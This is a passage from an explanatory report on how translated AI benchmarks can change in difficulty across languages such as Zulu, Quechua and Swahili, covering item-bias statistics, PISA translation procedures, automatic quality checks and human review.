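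Scores are easier to compare across languages when the test items are the same. For this reason, *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning, includes translated items as well as locally written ones. Native speakers wrote 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, often about local food, customs or objects. Two English speakers wrote another 103 items to be as culturally neutral as possible. These were machine-translated into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.

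The best model in Lingala, a Bantu language of Central Africa, scored 92% on the translated items and 72% on the native ones. In Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, the scores were 95% and 76%. *Global PIQA* interprets these gaps as a sign that cultural knowledge is weaker than language ability. Judged on the translated items alone, the models would have appeared to serve these speakers well.

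The real difference may be larger, because guessing would score 25% on the translated items, which have four options, and 50% on the native ones, which have two. Correcting for guessing gives about 89% on the translated Lingala items and 44% on the native ones. But the native sets vary in difficulty between languages, and with 100 items a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points.

Even neutral items do not suit every language. The team dropped an item about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Two items about compass directions could not be used in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east or west. In such cases an accurate translation can still fail to express the difference the item tests.

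### Natively written tests in African languages

Native tests are common, but mostly in languages with many resources. Of the 2,024 papers on multilingual benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 61.4% used material in its original language. The largest native collections come from exams. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 questions for *INCLUDE* in 44 languages, from school, professional and driving exams in 52 countries. They classified about a third of the questions as independent of region.

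INCLUDE-2.0 extends the collection to 91 languages, 32 of them African, and pairs every question with an English translation by GPT-5.5. These translations go into English, the reverse of MMLU's, so they can be used to test what a model loses when a local question is translated. On region-embedded questions, GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% in the original languages and 63.4% in English. A strong model may recognize local terms more easily in their original language.

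Most of the open models showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.5% on all questions in the original languages and 59.2% in English, which suggests that its weaker reading ability in those languages outweighed any benefit from local wording. These figures are averages over all the languages, so they don't describe any single African language.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed their test to separate what a model knows from how well it reads. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team put the same questions to the models about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with answers based on each country's official statistics. These are the average scores of eight models:

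| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 11% | 28% | 27% |

The first row shows the effect of missing knowledge. With no language barrier, models could answer about half of the questions on the UK or the US but only a fifth of those on Nigeria. Each column shows the effect of language, which was 9 points for Nigeria and 22 to 24 points for the other two countries. Language had less effect on the Nigerian questions because the models knew few of the answers to begin with.

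A developer who tested only American facts in English and Yoruba would find the 24-point loss from language but miss the 30-point gap in knowledge. Testing only Nigerian facts in both languages would show a 9-point loss and lead the developer to underestimate how badly the models handle Yoruba.

The size of the knowledge gap depends on the kind of fact. The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a single survey report. When the team tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96% of culture questions and 98% of politics questions, but only 26% of statistics questions.

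This may explain why *Afri-MCQA* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Native speakers wrote its 7,500 question-answer pairs about everyday culture in 15 African languages. According to Afolabi and colleagues, the paper used translated benchmarks to measure language ability and identified language as the main obstacle. They suggest that models already know much of this everyday culture, so the remaining obstacle is language.

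### What is available for Quechua?

Andean languages have fewer options. *Indigenous Languages Spoken in Argentina* (2025), a survey that covers Quechua and Aymara, lists 127,000 Spanish-Quechua sentence pairs for machine translation, about 29,000 words of Quechua text for grammatical tagging, and 220 hours of transcribed Quechua speech. For Aymara, it lists 900 Aymara-English pairs taken from dictionaries. These resources help developers build language tools, but none tests what a model knows about the Andes.

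The NaijaFacts design could fill part of this gap with only 100 questions. Quechua speakers in Peru could write questions about Peruvian statistics, local history and farming, and the team could add equivalent questions about Spain and the United States. Each question would need a Spanish version as well as an English one, because many Peruvian facts are documented mainly in Spanish. A model that answers correctly only in Spanish has learned the fact but cannot retrieve it in English or Quechua.

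## How can one tell whether an item has become harder in translation?

Reading an item next to its translation does not always reveal that it has changed. Hambleton (2002), in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, gives an example from a personality test. The English statement "Generally, I prefer to be by myself" became a French sentence that means "Generally, I prefer to be myself". The translators missed the error, and it stayed in the French test for many years. Hambleton concludes that a translated test, like a new one, needs a trial with real test-takers.

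Comparing the results of such a trial is also difficult. If 75% of pupils solve an item in English and 50% solve it in Zulu, the item may be harder in Zulu, or the Zulu group may have had worse teaching. Educational testers therefore compare people from the two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test.

### Equal ability, different chances

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. Here, one group reads the original and the other reads the translation:

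P(correct answer, given ability θ and the English version) ≠ P(correct answer, given ability θ and the translated version)

Nobody can observe ability directly, so testers use scores on the rest of the test instead. They sort people into bands with similar scores and compare how the two groups did on the item within each band. For items marked right or wrong, the classic method is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure.

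The numbers in the following example are invented. Four hundred people take a test in English, and 400 others take the translation. These are their answers to one item:

| Ability band | English, right / wrong | Translation, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 60 / 140 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 2.7 |
| High | 180 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 2.3 |
| Everyone, without bands | 300 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 3.0 |

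In the middle band, 80 of 100 people answer correctly in English and 60 of 100 in translation. The odds of a correct answer are 80/20 = 4 in English and 60/40 = 1.5 in translation, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means the item is equally hard in both versions, and a ratio above 1 means it is harder in translation. A translation that gives away the answer, like the Swedish "swimming feet", would push the ratio below 1.

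The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the bands into one ratio:

combined odds ratio = sum of (A·D/N) ÷ sum of (B·C/N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in English, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the translation, and N is the number of people in the band. The numerator is 18.7 + 16 + 12 = 46.7 and the denominator is 12 + 6 + 5.3 = 23.3, so the combined ratio is 2.0.

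Without the bands, the ratio would be 3.0, because the translation group has twice as many people in the low band as the other group and half as many in the high band. Matching people by band removes this difference between the groups, so the remaining difference is specific to the item.

If a translation makes an item harder for weak test-takers and easier for strong ones, a combined ratio may be close to 1 even though the difficulty changed for both groups.

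### When the whole test becomes harder

Matching people on the rest of the test works only if the rest has not changed in difficulty. Hambleton reports that translators in one country simplified the language of an entire mathematics test by one school grade, to help pupils understand it. The organizers learned of this only because the translators told them. A DIF analysis would probably have missed the change, because all the items became easier together.

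The Rasch model, a standard formula in testing, shows why. It gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ again converts a number into a probability. Suppose that a translation makes every item harder by the same amount, δ:

σ(θ − (b + δ)) = σ((θ − δ) − b)

The left side describes equally able people taking a harder test, and the right side describes less able people taking the original test. Both predict the same chance of success on every item, so no number of answers can distinguish them. If a Zulu translation is awkward throughout, a DIF analysis will therefore attribute the resulting lower scores to weaker ability in Zulu.

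The analysis can also mislead when only some items change. If 60 of 100 items become harder by one unit, the average difficulty rises by 0.6 units, which looks like weaker ability. Those 60 items then appear only about 0.4 units harder, and the other 40 appear about 0.6 units easier. A reviewer could waste time searching those 40 sound translations for clues to the answer.

The language itself can also change the difficulty of a whole test. Roux and van Staden (2025), in *Interpreting evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) against learner responses*, note that Zulu has longer words and denser passages than English and takes more time to read. With the same time limit, a Zulu test may be harder for people even if every sentence is correct. Van de Vijver and Hambleton call such effects method bias and note that detecting them requires additional data, such as results from a repeated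 test or a different kind of test.

### Anchor items and bilingual test-takers

Testers can partly solve this problem by matching people only on anchor items, which they have reason to believe are equally hard in both versions. The other items can then all become harder without distorting the measure of ability. The OECD, which runs PISA, uses a large set of common items as anchors between countries and languages, then checks whether the same difficulty estimate fits each item in every language group.

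Good anchors are hard to find for a Zulu mathematics test. Calculations written entirely in numerals could serve as anchors because translation does not change them, but a person or model can solve them without reading Zulu. Two test-takers with the same score on the calculations may differ greatly in how well they read Zulu, so a perfectly translated word problem could still show DIF.

Another remedy is to have bilingual people take both versions. Van de Vijver and Hambleton consider the similarity of the two groups a major advantage, but they warn that it is hard to find enough bilingual people, who are often better educated than the rest of the population.

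Bilingual people are also rarely equally strong in both languages. According to Roux and van Staden, most South African pupils switch in Grade 4 from being taught in their home language to being taught in English or Afrikaans. A Zulu speaker may therefore know the mathematical terms better in English and find even an excellent Zulu translation harder. Most bilingual Quechua speakers know Spanish, so the natural comparison for them is between the Quechua and Spanish versions.

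### How PISA checks its translations

PISA combines careful translation with statistical checks. Grisay, de Jong and colleagues (2007), in *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries*, describe the procedure:

1. The organizers prepare the test in English and French, with notes on likely translation problems.
2. Each country is asked to translate it twice, once from each source, and to merge the two translations.
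3. An independent professional translator, who is a native speaker of the target language, checks the result against the sources.
4. Pupils take the test in a field trial, and the organizers send each country a list of "dodgy" items with unexpected results.
5. The national team looks for an explanation. It can correct an item after the field trial, but after the main study it can only have the item left out of the analysis.

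For PISA 2022, the OECD still required two independent translations, merged by a third person, and independent verification.

Even this procedure does not make all versions equivalent. Grisay and colleagues compared the difficulty of 201 science items across 70 national versions from the PISA 2006 field trial. A single pattern of difficulty common to all versions explained 79% of the variation. After the researchers also subtracted random error, only a small part of the variation remained in more than two thirds of the versions, but 43% remained in both the Azeri and Tunisian Arabic versions.

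Whether a language was Indo-European, like English and French, accounted for 56% of the differences in this measure between versions. The measure was only weakly related to the number of serious errors the checkers had found (a correlation of 0.20), partly because the countries had corrected most of those errors before the trial. Grisay and colleagues also found that many of the affected countries were poorer and that their pupils often scored low, so language was not the only possible cause.

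No version was in a language of sub-Saharan Africa or an Indigenous language of the Americas. Zulu and Quechua, like Azeri, are not Indo-European, so translations into them could plausibly show a pattern like the Azeri version's, even after careful checking.

The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) gives more general advice in 18 guidelines, four of them on confirming that an adapted test works. Under the first edition, which van de Vijver and Hambleton describe, developers should provide statistical evidence that each question is equivalent in all groups. They should not use non-equivalent questions to compare groups, but may use them in scores for a single group. By the same reasoning, a sound Zulu benchmark item with DIF could help to rank models in Zulu but should not count toward the gap between their Zulu and English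 scores.

### Evidence from pupils who read Zulu

Roux and van Staden applied the method to PIRLS, an international reading study of Grade 4 pupils. They analyzed the answers of 836 South African pupils who read a story called "The Pearl" in English, Afrikaans or Zulu. Three of the 15 items showed DIF, even though the translations had passed national and international checks and a back-translation. After examining some of the pupils' written answers, they concluded that the items had no systematic bias.

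The Zulu text shows how a passage can pass such checks and still be harder. In English, the boy in the story learns that pearls grow inside "oysters, a kind of shellfish that lives in the sea". The Zulu sentence uses the same root, *-mbaza*, for both "oyster" and "shellfish", so it explains the word with itself. The passage also uses a different word for oyster, *kokhwathu*, and a pupil has to work out that the two words mean the same animal.

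In *Investigating measurement invariance in PIRLS 2021 across English and isiZulu language groups*, Mthimkhulu, Roux and Mihai (2024) found that some items of a passage about octopuses also worked differently in English and Zulu. In their sample, 226 pupils read the passage in English and 279 in Zulu. Across the whole study, South African pupils averaged 387 points in English and 267 in Zulu, on a scale with an international midpoint of 500.

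Such a large gap makes matching difficult because the highest bands contain few Zulu readers and the lowest bands few English readers. Mthimkhulu and colleagues mention other possible causes of the gap, such as teachers' qualifications and resources at home and at school. The DIF results cannot show how many of the 120 points come from the translation.

### What changes when the test-takers are AI models

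AI models make one part of the method easier because the same model can answer an item in English and Zulu in separate sessions, with no memory of the first version when it answers the second.

But there are few models to test. A typical study has 100 or fewer, whereas about 1,400 German pupils answered each test booklet in the 2006 field trial. In the middle band of the invented example, with 100 people in each group, the odds ratio of 2.7 has a margin of error from about 1.4 to 5.0. If only 20 models were in that band and their success rates were still 80% and 60%, the margin would run from about 0.6 to 11, so the item could be much harder in translation or not harder at all.

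Many models are also related, because developers often fine-tune several from the same base model or train them on similar text, so they tend to fail the same items. A hundred models may then provide only as much evidence as a few dozen unrelated ones, and a standard significance test will give p-values that are too low. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with one model family left out at a time, as Thellmann and colleagues did in their comparison of translated and native tests.

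Testing the same model in both languages does not ensure equal ability either, because a model may be better at English than at Swahili, and the size of this gap varies between models. Some models may also have been trained on the English items and their answers. This would make the English version unusually easy for them, so even an accurate translation would look too hard.

### DIF in translated AI benchmarks

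Few studies have applied differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to translated AI benchmarks. The main one, by Dhar and colleagues, compares item difficulties on MGSM and part of Global MMLU, using open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They know of no earlier systematic work of this kind.

They fitted the Rasch model separately in each language. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, aligned the English and translated scales on them, and tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier. The table shows the results for Global MMLU. Shifts are in logits (the natural log of the odds), so the odds ratio of 2.0 in the invented example is a shift of about 0.7.

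| Language | Items with a significant shift from English | Average size of shift, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.1 |
| French | 22% | 1.1 |
| German | 25% | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.4 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.4 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.7 |

On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items shifted significantly, and the share was highest in Swahili and Telugu, at 63%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an item of medium difficulty. These averages count shifts in both directions, so they do not show how much scores fell. They are also somewhat too high, because random error in the estimates makes shifts in either direction look larger.

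Dhar and colleagues' method could detect only shifts in difficulty relative to the anchors. If a translation made every Swahili item harder by the same amount, the ranking of the items would stay the same, and aligning the scales on the anchors would remove the change. They conclude that the instability comes from particular items and not from a language as a whole, but their method cannot rule out that the Swahili test also became harder throughout.

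A shift in difficulty does not by itself show what caused it. In Global MMLU, 45% of the items in science, technology and mathematics shifted, compared with 24% in the humanities. Cultural knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, since Singh and colleagues found hardly any culturally sensitive items in the science group. Other possible causes are technical terms and the models' weakness in particular topics when the text is in another language.

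The method also flags many items, including about 118 of the 187 MGSM problems tested in Swahili. Peter and colleagues, who looked for problems that strong models failed, changed no more than 52 of the 250 problems in any language. Many of the shifts that Dhar and colleagues found may therefore reflect how small models process Swahili rather than translation errors. A developer with a limited budget could start by having a Swahili speaker check the items that shifted most against the English.

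Neither benchmark includes Zulu or Quechua. The Swahili results suggest that many Zulu items would shift too, and researchers could test this on the Zulu version of MMLU-ProX. The method may not work yet for Quechua because, as with Peter and colleagues' search, wrong answers reveal little about an item when most models are guessing.

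## What do automatic checks catch?

An analysis of differential item functioning can begin only after many people or models have answered the items. Other automatic checks need only the translation and its original, so developers can run them before anybody takes the test. Five errors, most of them from earlier examples, show how these checks differ:

- A name translated literally: the Zulu words for a white wall in place of "Whitehall".
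- A changed weekday: German *Donnerstag* ("Thursday") for "Tuesday" in a math problem.
- A wrong agreement prefix: Zulu *Ngawo-11:29* instead of *Ngabo-11:29*.
- The wrong dialect: *ashko* for "dog" in a Quechua benchmark that otherwise uses *allku*.
- An easier wording: the Swedish word for "webbed feet", literally "swimming feet", which gives away the answer.

### Structural checks

A structural check is an ordinary program that compares the form of each translated item with the original. It does not process the meaning of either text, so it works equally well in every language.

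*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* checked four things in EU20: whether the answer key matches the English one, whether any question or option is empty, whether each item is in the same part of the dataset as in English, and whether it exists in all 20 languages. The answer keys all matched. But 327 of the 10,042 main items in HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best continuation of a text, had empty answer options in at least one language. Many HellaSwag options are sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have handled poorly.

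The audit also found a mistake in how the developers had assembled the translated HellaSwag. Prompts often include a few solved examples before each question, and here those examples came from 99 of the test's own items. A prompt could therefore occasionally contain the answer to its own question, but this was so rare that it raised scores by at most 0.08 percentage points.

Other rules could catch more errors. A search for duplicate options would find a Slovenian MMLU item, described by Thellmann and colleagues, in which the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical. Comparing the numbers in the original and the translation would catch some errors but miss those that leave the numbers unchanged. A French history item kept the years 600 and 1450 but moved them from C.E. to B.C.E., and a Romanian math problem kept its prices but changed pounds to kilograms.

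Rules catch only the errors that a developer anticipated. A list of weekdays in both languages would catch the change from Tuesday to Thursday, and a list of words from other dialects would catch *ashko*. No simple rule would catch the Zulu prefix error, because the correct form depends on the noun that the time expression refers to.

### Back-translation

Back-translation translates a translation back into the source language so that a person or program can compare the result with the original. It needs a second translation system, or the same system run in reverse. "Thursday" and "white wall" would probably both come back unchanged, so a reviewer who knows no German or Zulu could spot them.

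A bad translation can still produce perfect English when translated back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, cites an example from early research, the idiom "tit for tat". A word-for-word translation may be nonsense in the other language, but translating it back word for word restores the English. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores models on such round trips, notes that a good translation may also be garbled when translated back.

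A strong translation system also hides errors by repairing them. It would probably turn *Ngawo-11:29* into "at 11:29", as a Zulu reader would. It would translate both *allku* and *ashko* as "dog", and the Swedish word as "webbed feet". The English would show none of these three errors. PIRLS's Zulu story about pearls also passed a back-translation, although it explains "oyster" with a word from the same root.

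A program that compares the back-translation with the original can miss errors. Many such programs calculate how many characters or words the two texts share, so one wrong word in a 40-word question hardly lowers the score. In *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about Indian government data, a Bengali translation asked for a list in ascending instead of descending order. The back-translation would probably differ from the original by a single word, and "ascending" and "descending" share most of their letters.

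Back-translation can still help reviewers decide which items to check first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A system translated each one back into Pali, and a program ranked the results by how much of the original wording was missing. Reviewing the worst-ranked 20% would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. Only 23.2% of the selected translations had a major error. The sample contained extra high-risk passages, which made the errors easier to find than in an ordinary dataset. A score based mainly on how unusual the source passage was caught slightly more of the major errors, 71.0%, without any back-translation.

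*INVAR-Agri* cites a study in which back-translation raised the confidence of 52 users but not the quality of their translations. In another study, with physicians, back-translation revealed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone. The best-known family of programs for this is COMET, some versions of which also use a reference translation by a person. A COMET model has two parts:

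predicted score = f(e(source), e(translation))

The encoder, e, is a language model trained on text in many languages. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small neural network, f, turns both lists into one score. Developers train the model on translations that people have rated, to minimize the average of (predicted score − human score)². The method therefore depends on text in the target language for the encoder and on human ratings to train the model to score translations.

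One score for a whole sentence can hide a wrong word. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used COMET to choose the best of many candidate translations between German and English, and it often chose one with a wrong number or name. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) also describe such programs as sometimes unreliable on names and numbers in *BLEU Meets COMET*. These tests used older versions, so newer ones may do better on the weekday and Whitehall.

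Automatic checks can also miss problems with dialect and style. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) lists several inputs that can receive misleading scores, including empty translations, text in the wrong language and translationese. If COMET can mis-score a translation in the wrong language, it is unlikely to detect a word from a neighboring dialect.

Scores also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to quality. Dawar and colleagues scored 5,160 machine translations into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and sent the 408 that scored below 0.737 to native speakers. This threshold selected 26.0% of the Marathi translations but only 1.5% to 6.2% of those in each other language, so about two-thirds of the translations sent for review were Marathi. They attribute this to how the program scores Marathi, not to worse translations. A separate threshold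 for each language would have spread the reviewers' time more evenly.

The COMET scores also did not predict which questions were harder for the models. Models did 12.2 points worse than in English on the third of the questions with the best COMET scores, and 11.1 points worse on the third with the worst scores. Translation errors may have had little effect on this benchmark, or COMET may have missed the errors that mattered.

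### Language models that mark errors

A large language model can list individual errors instead of giving a single score. The usual instructions follow MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for human reviewers. The model receives the source and the translation and marks each error span, which is the exact stretch of text that is wrong, with a type such as mistranslation or grammar and a severity. A common formula turns the marks into a score:

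MQM penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

For benchmarks, the individual error marks are more useful than the total score. A translation loses 5 points for a changed weekday that makes the answer key wrong, the same as for five clumsy phrases that don't affect the answer.

Thellmann and colleagues tested how well automatic error marks agree with those of professional translators. One professional per language marked the errors in 25 EU20 items, 225 in total, across nine languages: Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovenian. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL then marked the same texts. Two marks counted as a match if they overlapped by at least 80% of the shorter one.

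The results are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a checker's marks that are right and R is the share of the errors that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Checker | Share of the translators' errors found | Mean F1 | Errors marked per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | – | – | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 0.23 | 2.7 |
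| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 0.13 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors, though most of those it flagged were real. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian, but these differences are uncertain because there were only 25 items per language.

Professionals also disagree with each other, so a judge is not expected to reach 1. Thellmann and colleagues had only one translator per language, so they could not measure this disagreement. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had several experts mark the same English–Russian translations, and the experts' F1 with each other was only 0.455. Against the same experts, a combination of three language models reached 0.521 and xCOMET-XXL reached 0.243. The two studies matched spans differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but GPT-5.2's 0.55 seems close to what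 a second professional would achieve.

GPT-5.2 did much better at deciding whether an item contained any error, with an F1 of 0.95. But most items had errors, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. If 80 of 100 items had an error, a judge that flagged all 100 would score 0.89.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared people and models on 70 language pairs and two public datasets. The models had particular trouble with minor errors and with text in the wrong language or variant. On English–German and Chinese–English translations, F1 on minor errors was 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. A harmless Zulu prefix error is minor, and *ashko* is a wrong variant, so a judge could easily miss both. The models also often gave the wrong position for the words they had marked, so the team had to search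 the text for the quoted words instead.

### The quality audit of EU20

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* scored the items with xCOMET-XXL and had three language models mark errors, counting an item as error-free if at least two of the models found none. The table gives the range of median xCOMET scores across the 20 languages and the share of error-free items.

| Benchmark | Median xCOMET-XXL score | Items without errors |
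|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.97 to 0.98 | 72.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.83 to 0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.79 to 0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag (text continuation) | 0.42 to 0.65 | 19.3% |

Both methods rank ARC best and HellaSwag worst, and scores varied more between benchmarks than between languages. This helps in deciding what humans should review first. Part of the pattern comes from length, since longer translations scored lower and HellaSwag has the longest items. Longer texts have more room for error, but the metric may also penalize length itself.

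The percentages themselves are less reliable. The three judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral-Large, which had the lowest F1 scores in the later test against professional translators. They marked far fewer errors than the translators did, so the true share of error-free items is probably lower than reported.

The audit also compared three versions of MMLU in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. In all five languages, xCOMET-XXL gave the unedited DeepL version a higher median score than the human-corrected version from Global MMLU. The audit suggests that DeepL's phrasing fits the metric slightly better. DeepL's drafts may have been better, but if the metric scores machine phrasing higher, it could also favor wording that makes an item easier for a model.

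### Which check would find which error?

Nobody has run all four checks on the same five errors, so the table shows the likely results based on the studies above, assuming the programs handle the language well.

| Error | Structural check | Back-translation | Quality estimation | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name translated literally | With a list of names | Likely | Unreliable | Likely |
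| Changed weekday | With a list of weekdays | Likely | Unreliable | Likely |
| Wrong agreement prefix | No | Only if the meaning changes | Unreliable | Sometimes |
| Wrong dialect | With a list of words | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Easier wording | No | No | No | No |

All four checks miss the easier wording because it is a correct translation. Only an analysis of test-takers' answers could reveal it.

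Any check that compares a translation with the English original will also miss errors in the original. One ARC item in English asks about "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets", and the German version accurately translates the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*.

### Do the checks work in African languages?

AfriCOMET is a version of COMET whose encoder had extra training on African languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo et al., 2024) used it to check the professional translations of its sentence-pair test. Most translations scored between 0.7 and 1.0, including those in Zulu, but the average was only about 0.5 in Lingala, Twi and Wolof. The paper concludes that the scores for these three languages are unreliable because the encoder was not trained on them. As evidence, it cites AfriCOMET's weak agreement with human ratings in Twi, where the correlation was 0.279 and the rank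 correlation was 0.060.

High scores need the same caution. Ewe and Luganda apparently scored well, but they are also missing from the African languages that Adelani and colleagues list for the encoder. A metric trained on little or no data in a language can score translations too high as well as too low.

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 human ratings of translations into 13 African languages and trained a new metric on most of them. They compared this metric with AfriCOMET and with language models given five rated examples. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings when no reference translation was available.

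| Language | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Yoruba | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Twi | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wolof | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Average of ten languages | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The new ratings helped greatly in Twi and Wolof. SSA-COMET nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on average and took less than two minutes per language, so it is much faster to run on a large benchmark. It failed in Emakhuwa, which its encoder was not trained on, while Gemini did moderately well. These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree better with people.

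These correlations also depend on the type of text. With a reference translation, SSA-COMET reached 0.70 on Twi news but 0.19 on Twi sentences from an older dataset based on Wikipedia. The items in a benchmark may not resemble either type of text.

Zulu is missing from the table because Li and colleagues left it out of the test set. The two Zulu raters hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.107 on 300 shared translations, perhaps because Zulu translations generally scored well and differed only slightly. The study therefore does not show how well the metric works in Zulu. The nearest evidence is from Xhosa, a closely related language. In the older dataset, SSA-COMET's rank correlation for Xhosa was 0.16, although its ordinary correlation was 0.49, so it could probably recognize the worst translations but not rank the rest.

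### Quechua and the circularity problem

Nobody appears to have validated a quality metric on Quechua. *FUSE* (2025), a metric for Indigenous languages of the Americas, matches human ratings more closely than simple word-overlap measures do, but the languages it lists are Bribri, Guarani and Nahuatl.

The original COMET would probably fail in Quechua because its encoder, XLM-R, did only slightly better than guessing on AmericasNLI. For languages with long, complex words, *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2023) recommends chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters and does not need a trained model. But chrF compares a translation with a human reference, and a team with good human translations of every Quechua item would already have its benchmark. chrF is therefore mainly useful for choosing a translation system on a small sample.

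Automatic checks are circular because quality metrics and translation systems both need Quechua text, along with bilingual raters for the metrics and human translations for the systems. Where these are scarce, both programs are likely to be weak, so the check will be least reliable where translations most need it. Back-translation has the same flaw. A system that learned a wrong Quechua word from its Spanish–Quechua sentence pairs may use that word when translating into Quechua, then turn it back into the correct Spanish, so the check misses the error.

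The problem can also spread to the ratings. Li and colleagues compared the two Zulu raters with an earlier AfriCOMET model, kept the one who agreed with it more, and used that rater's ratings to train SSA-COMET. The choice was reasonable, since the two correlations were only 0.32 and 0.27 and the team had no better standard. But if AfriCOMET has a systematic fault in Zulu, SSA-COMET may have the same fault.

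Some evidence suggests that metrics can work in a language even without training on ratings in it. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that COMET and a similar metric agreed with human judgments better than word-overlap measures did, although neither had been trained on rated Esperanto translations. Esperanto is an easy case, because its vocabulary comes mostly from European languages with plenty of text. Gemini's result in Emakhuwa is more encouraging for Quechua, but Gemini had been given five rated examples.

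In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the rank correlation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.58 to 0.47 without those examples. Popov and colleagues found that poorly annotated examples can be worse than none, so a Quechua judge would need at least a few ratings by people who know the language well.

More ratings are not very expensive. Li and colleagues paid each rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings and translators about $700 for 1,500 reference sentences, for a total of roughly $1,900 per language with two raters. Quechua would probably cost more, because bilingual raters are harder to find. Paid ratings may also be unusable, since the two Zulu raters disagreed even though both had passed a selection test.

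## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

People who read the language can catch errors that automatic checks miss, such as a wrong agreement prefix in Zulu or a word from another variety of Quechua. How many they catch depends on how much of the translation they read, what the benchmark team asks them to judge, and how well they know the subject.

### Six review procedures

| Benchmark | First draft | Who checked it | How much they checked |
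|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | Professional translators | Professional reviewers | A sample, which needed a quality score of 90% to pass |
| IrokoBench | Professional translators | A coordinator for each language | The translations, before paying for them |
| MMLU-ProX | An AI model | Two professional translators per language | 280 of 11,829 items, in 15 of 28 languages |
| Winogrande in eight African languages | Freelance translators | One validator, then two evaluators | All 3,674 items |
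| Global MMLU | Google Translate | Paid editors in four languages, volunteers in 11 | Part of the test |
| KyrgyzLLM-Bench (translated tests) | Two AI models | One student edited each item and another verified it | All items |

For IrokoBench, Adelani and colleagues had the coordinators recruit the translators and correct poor translations. The translators were paid only after this review, which gave them a reason to work carefully, but the coordinators were judging people they had chosen themselves.

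For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each item, criticize its own translation and revise it. A second model then looked for serious discrepancies, which people corrected. Finally, professional translators rated 20 random items from each of 14 disciplines for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale of 1 to 5. If both translators scored a discipline below 3 on any measure, the team retranslated that whole discipline. This happened only once, for law in Yoruba.

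*Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) recruited all workers for the African Winogrande on Upwork, a website for freelancers. A validator corrected each translation, and two evaluators then rated the corrected version as good, incorrect but understandable, or completely wrong.

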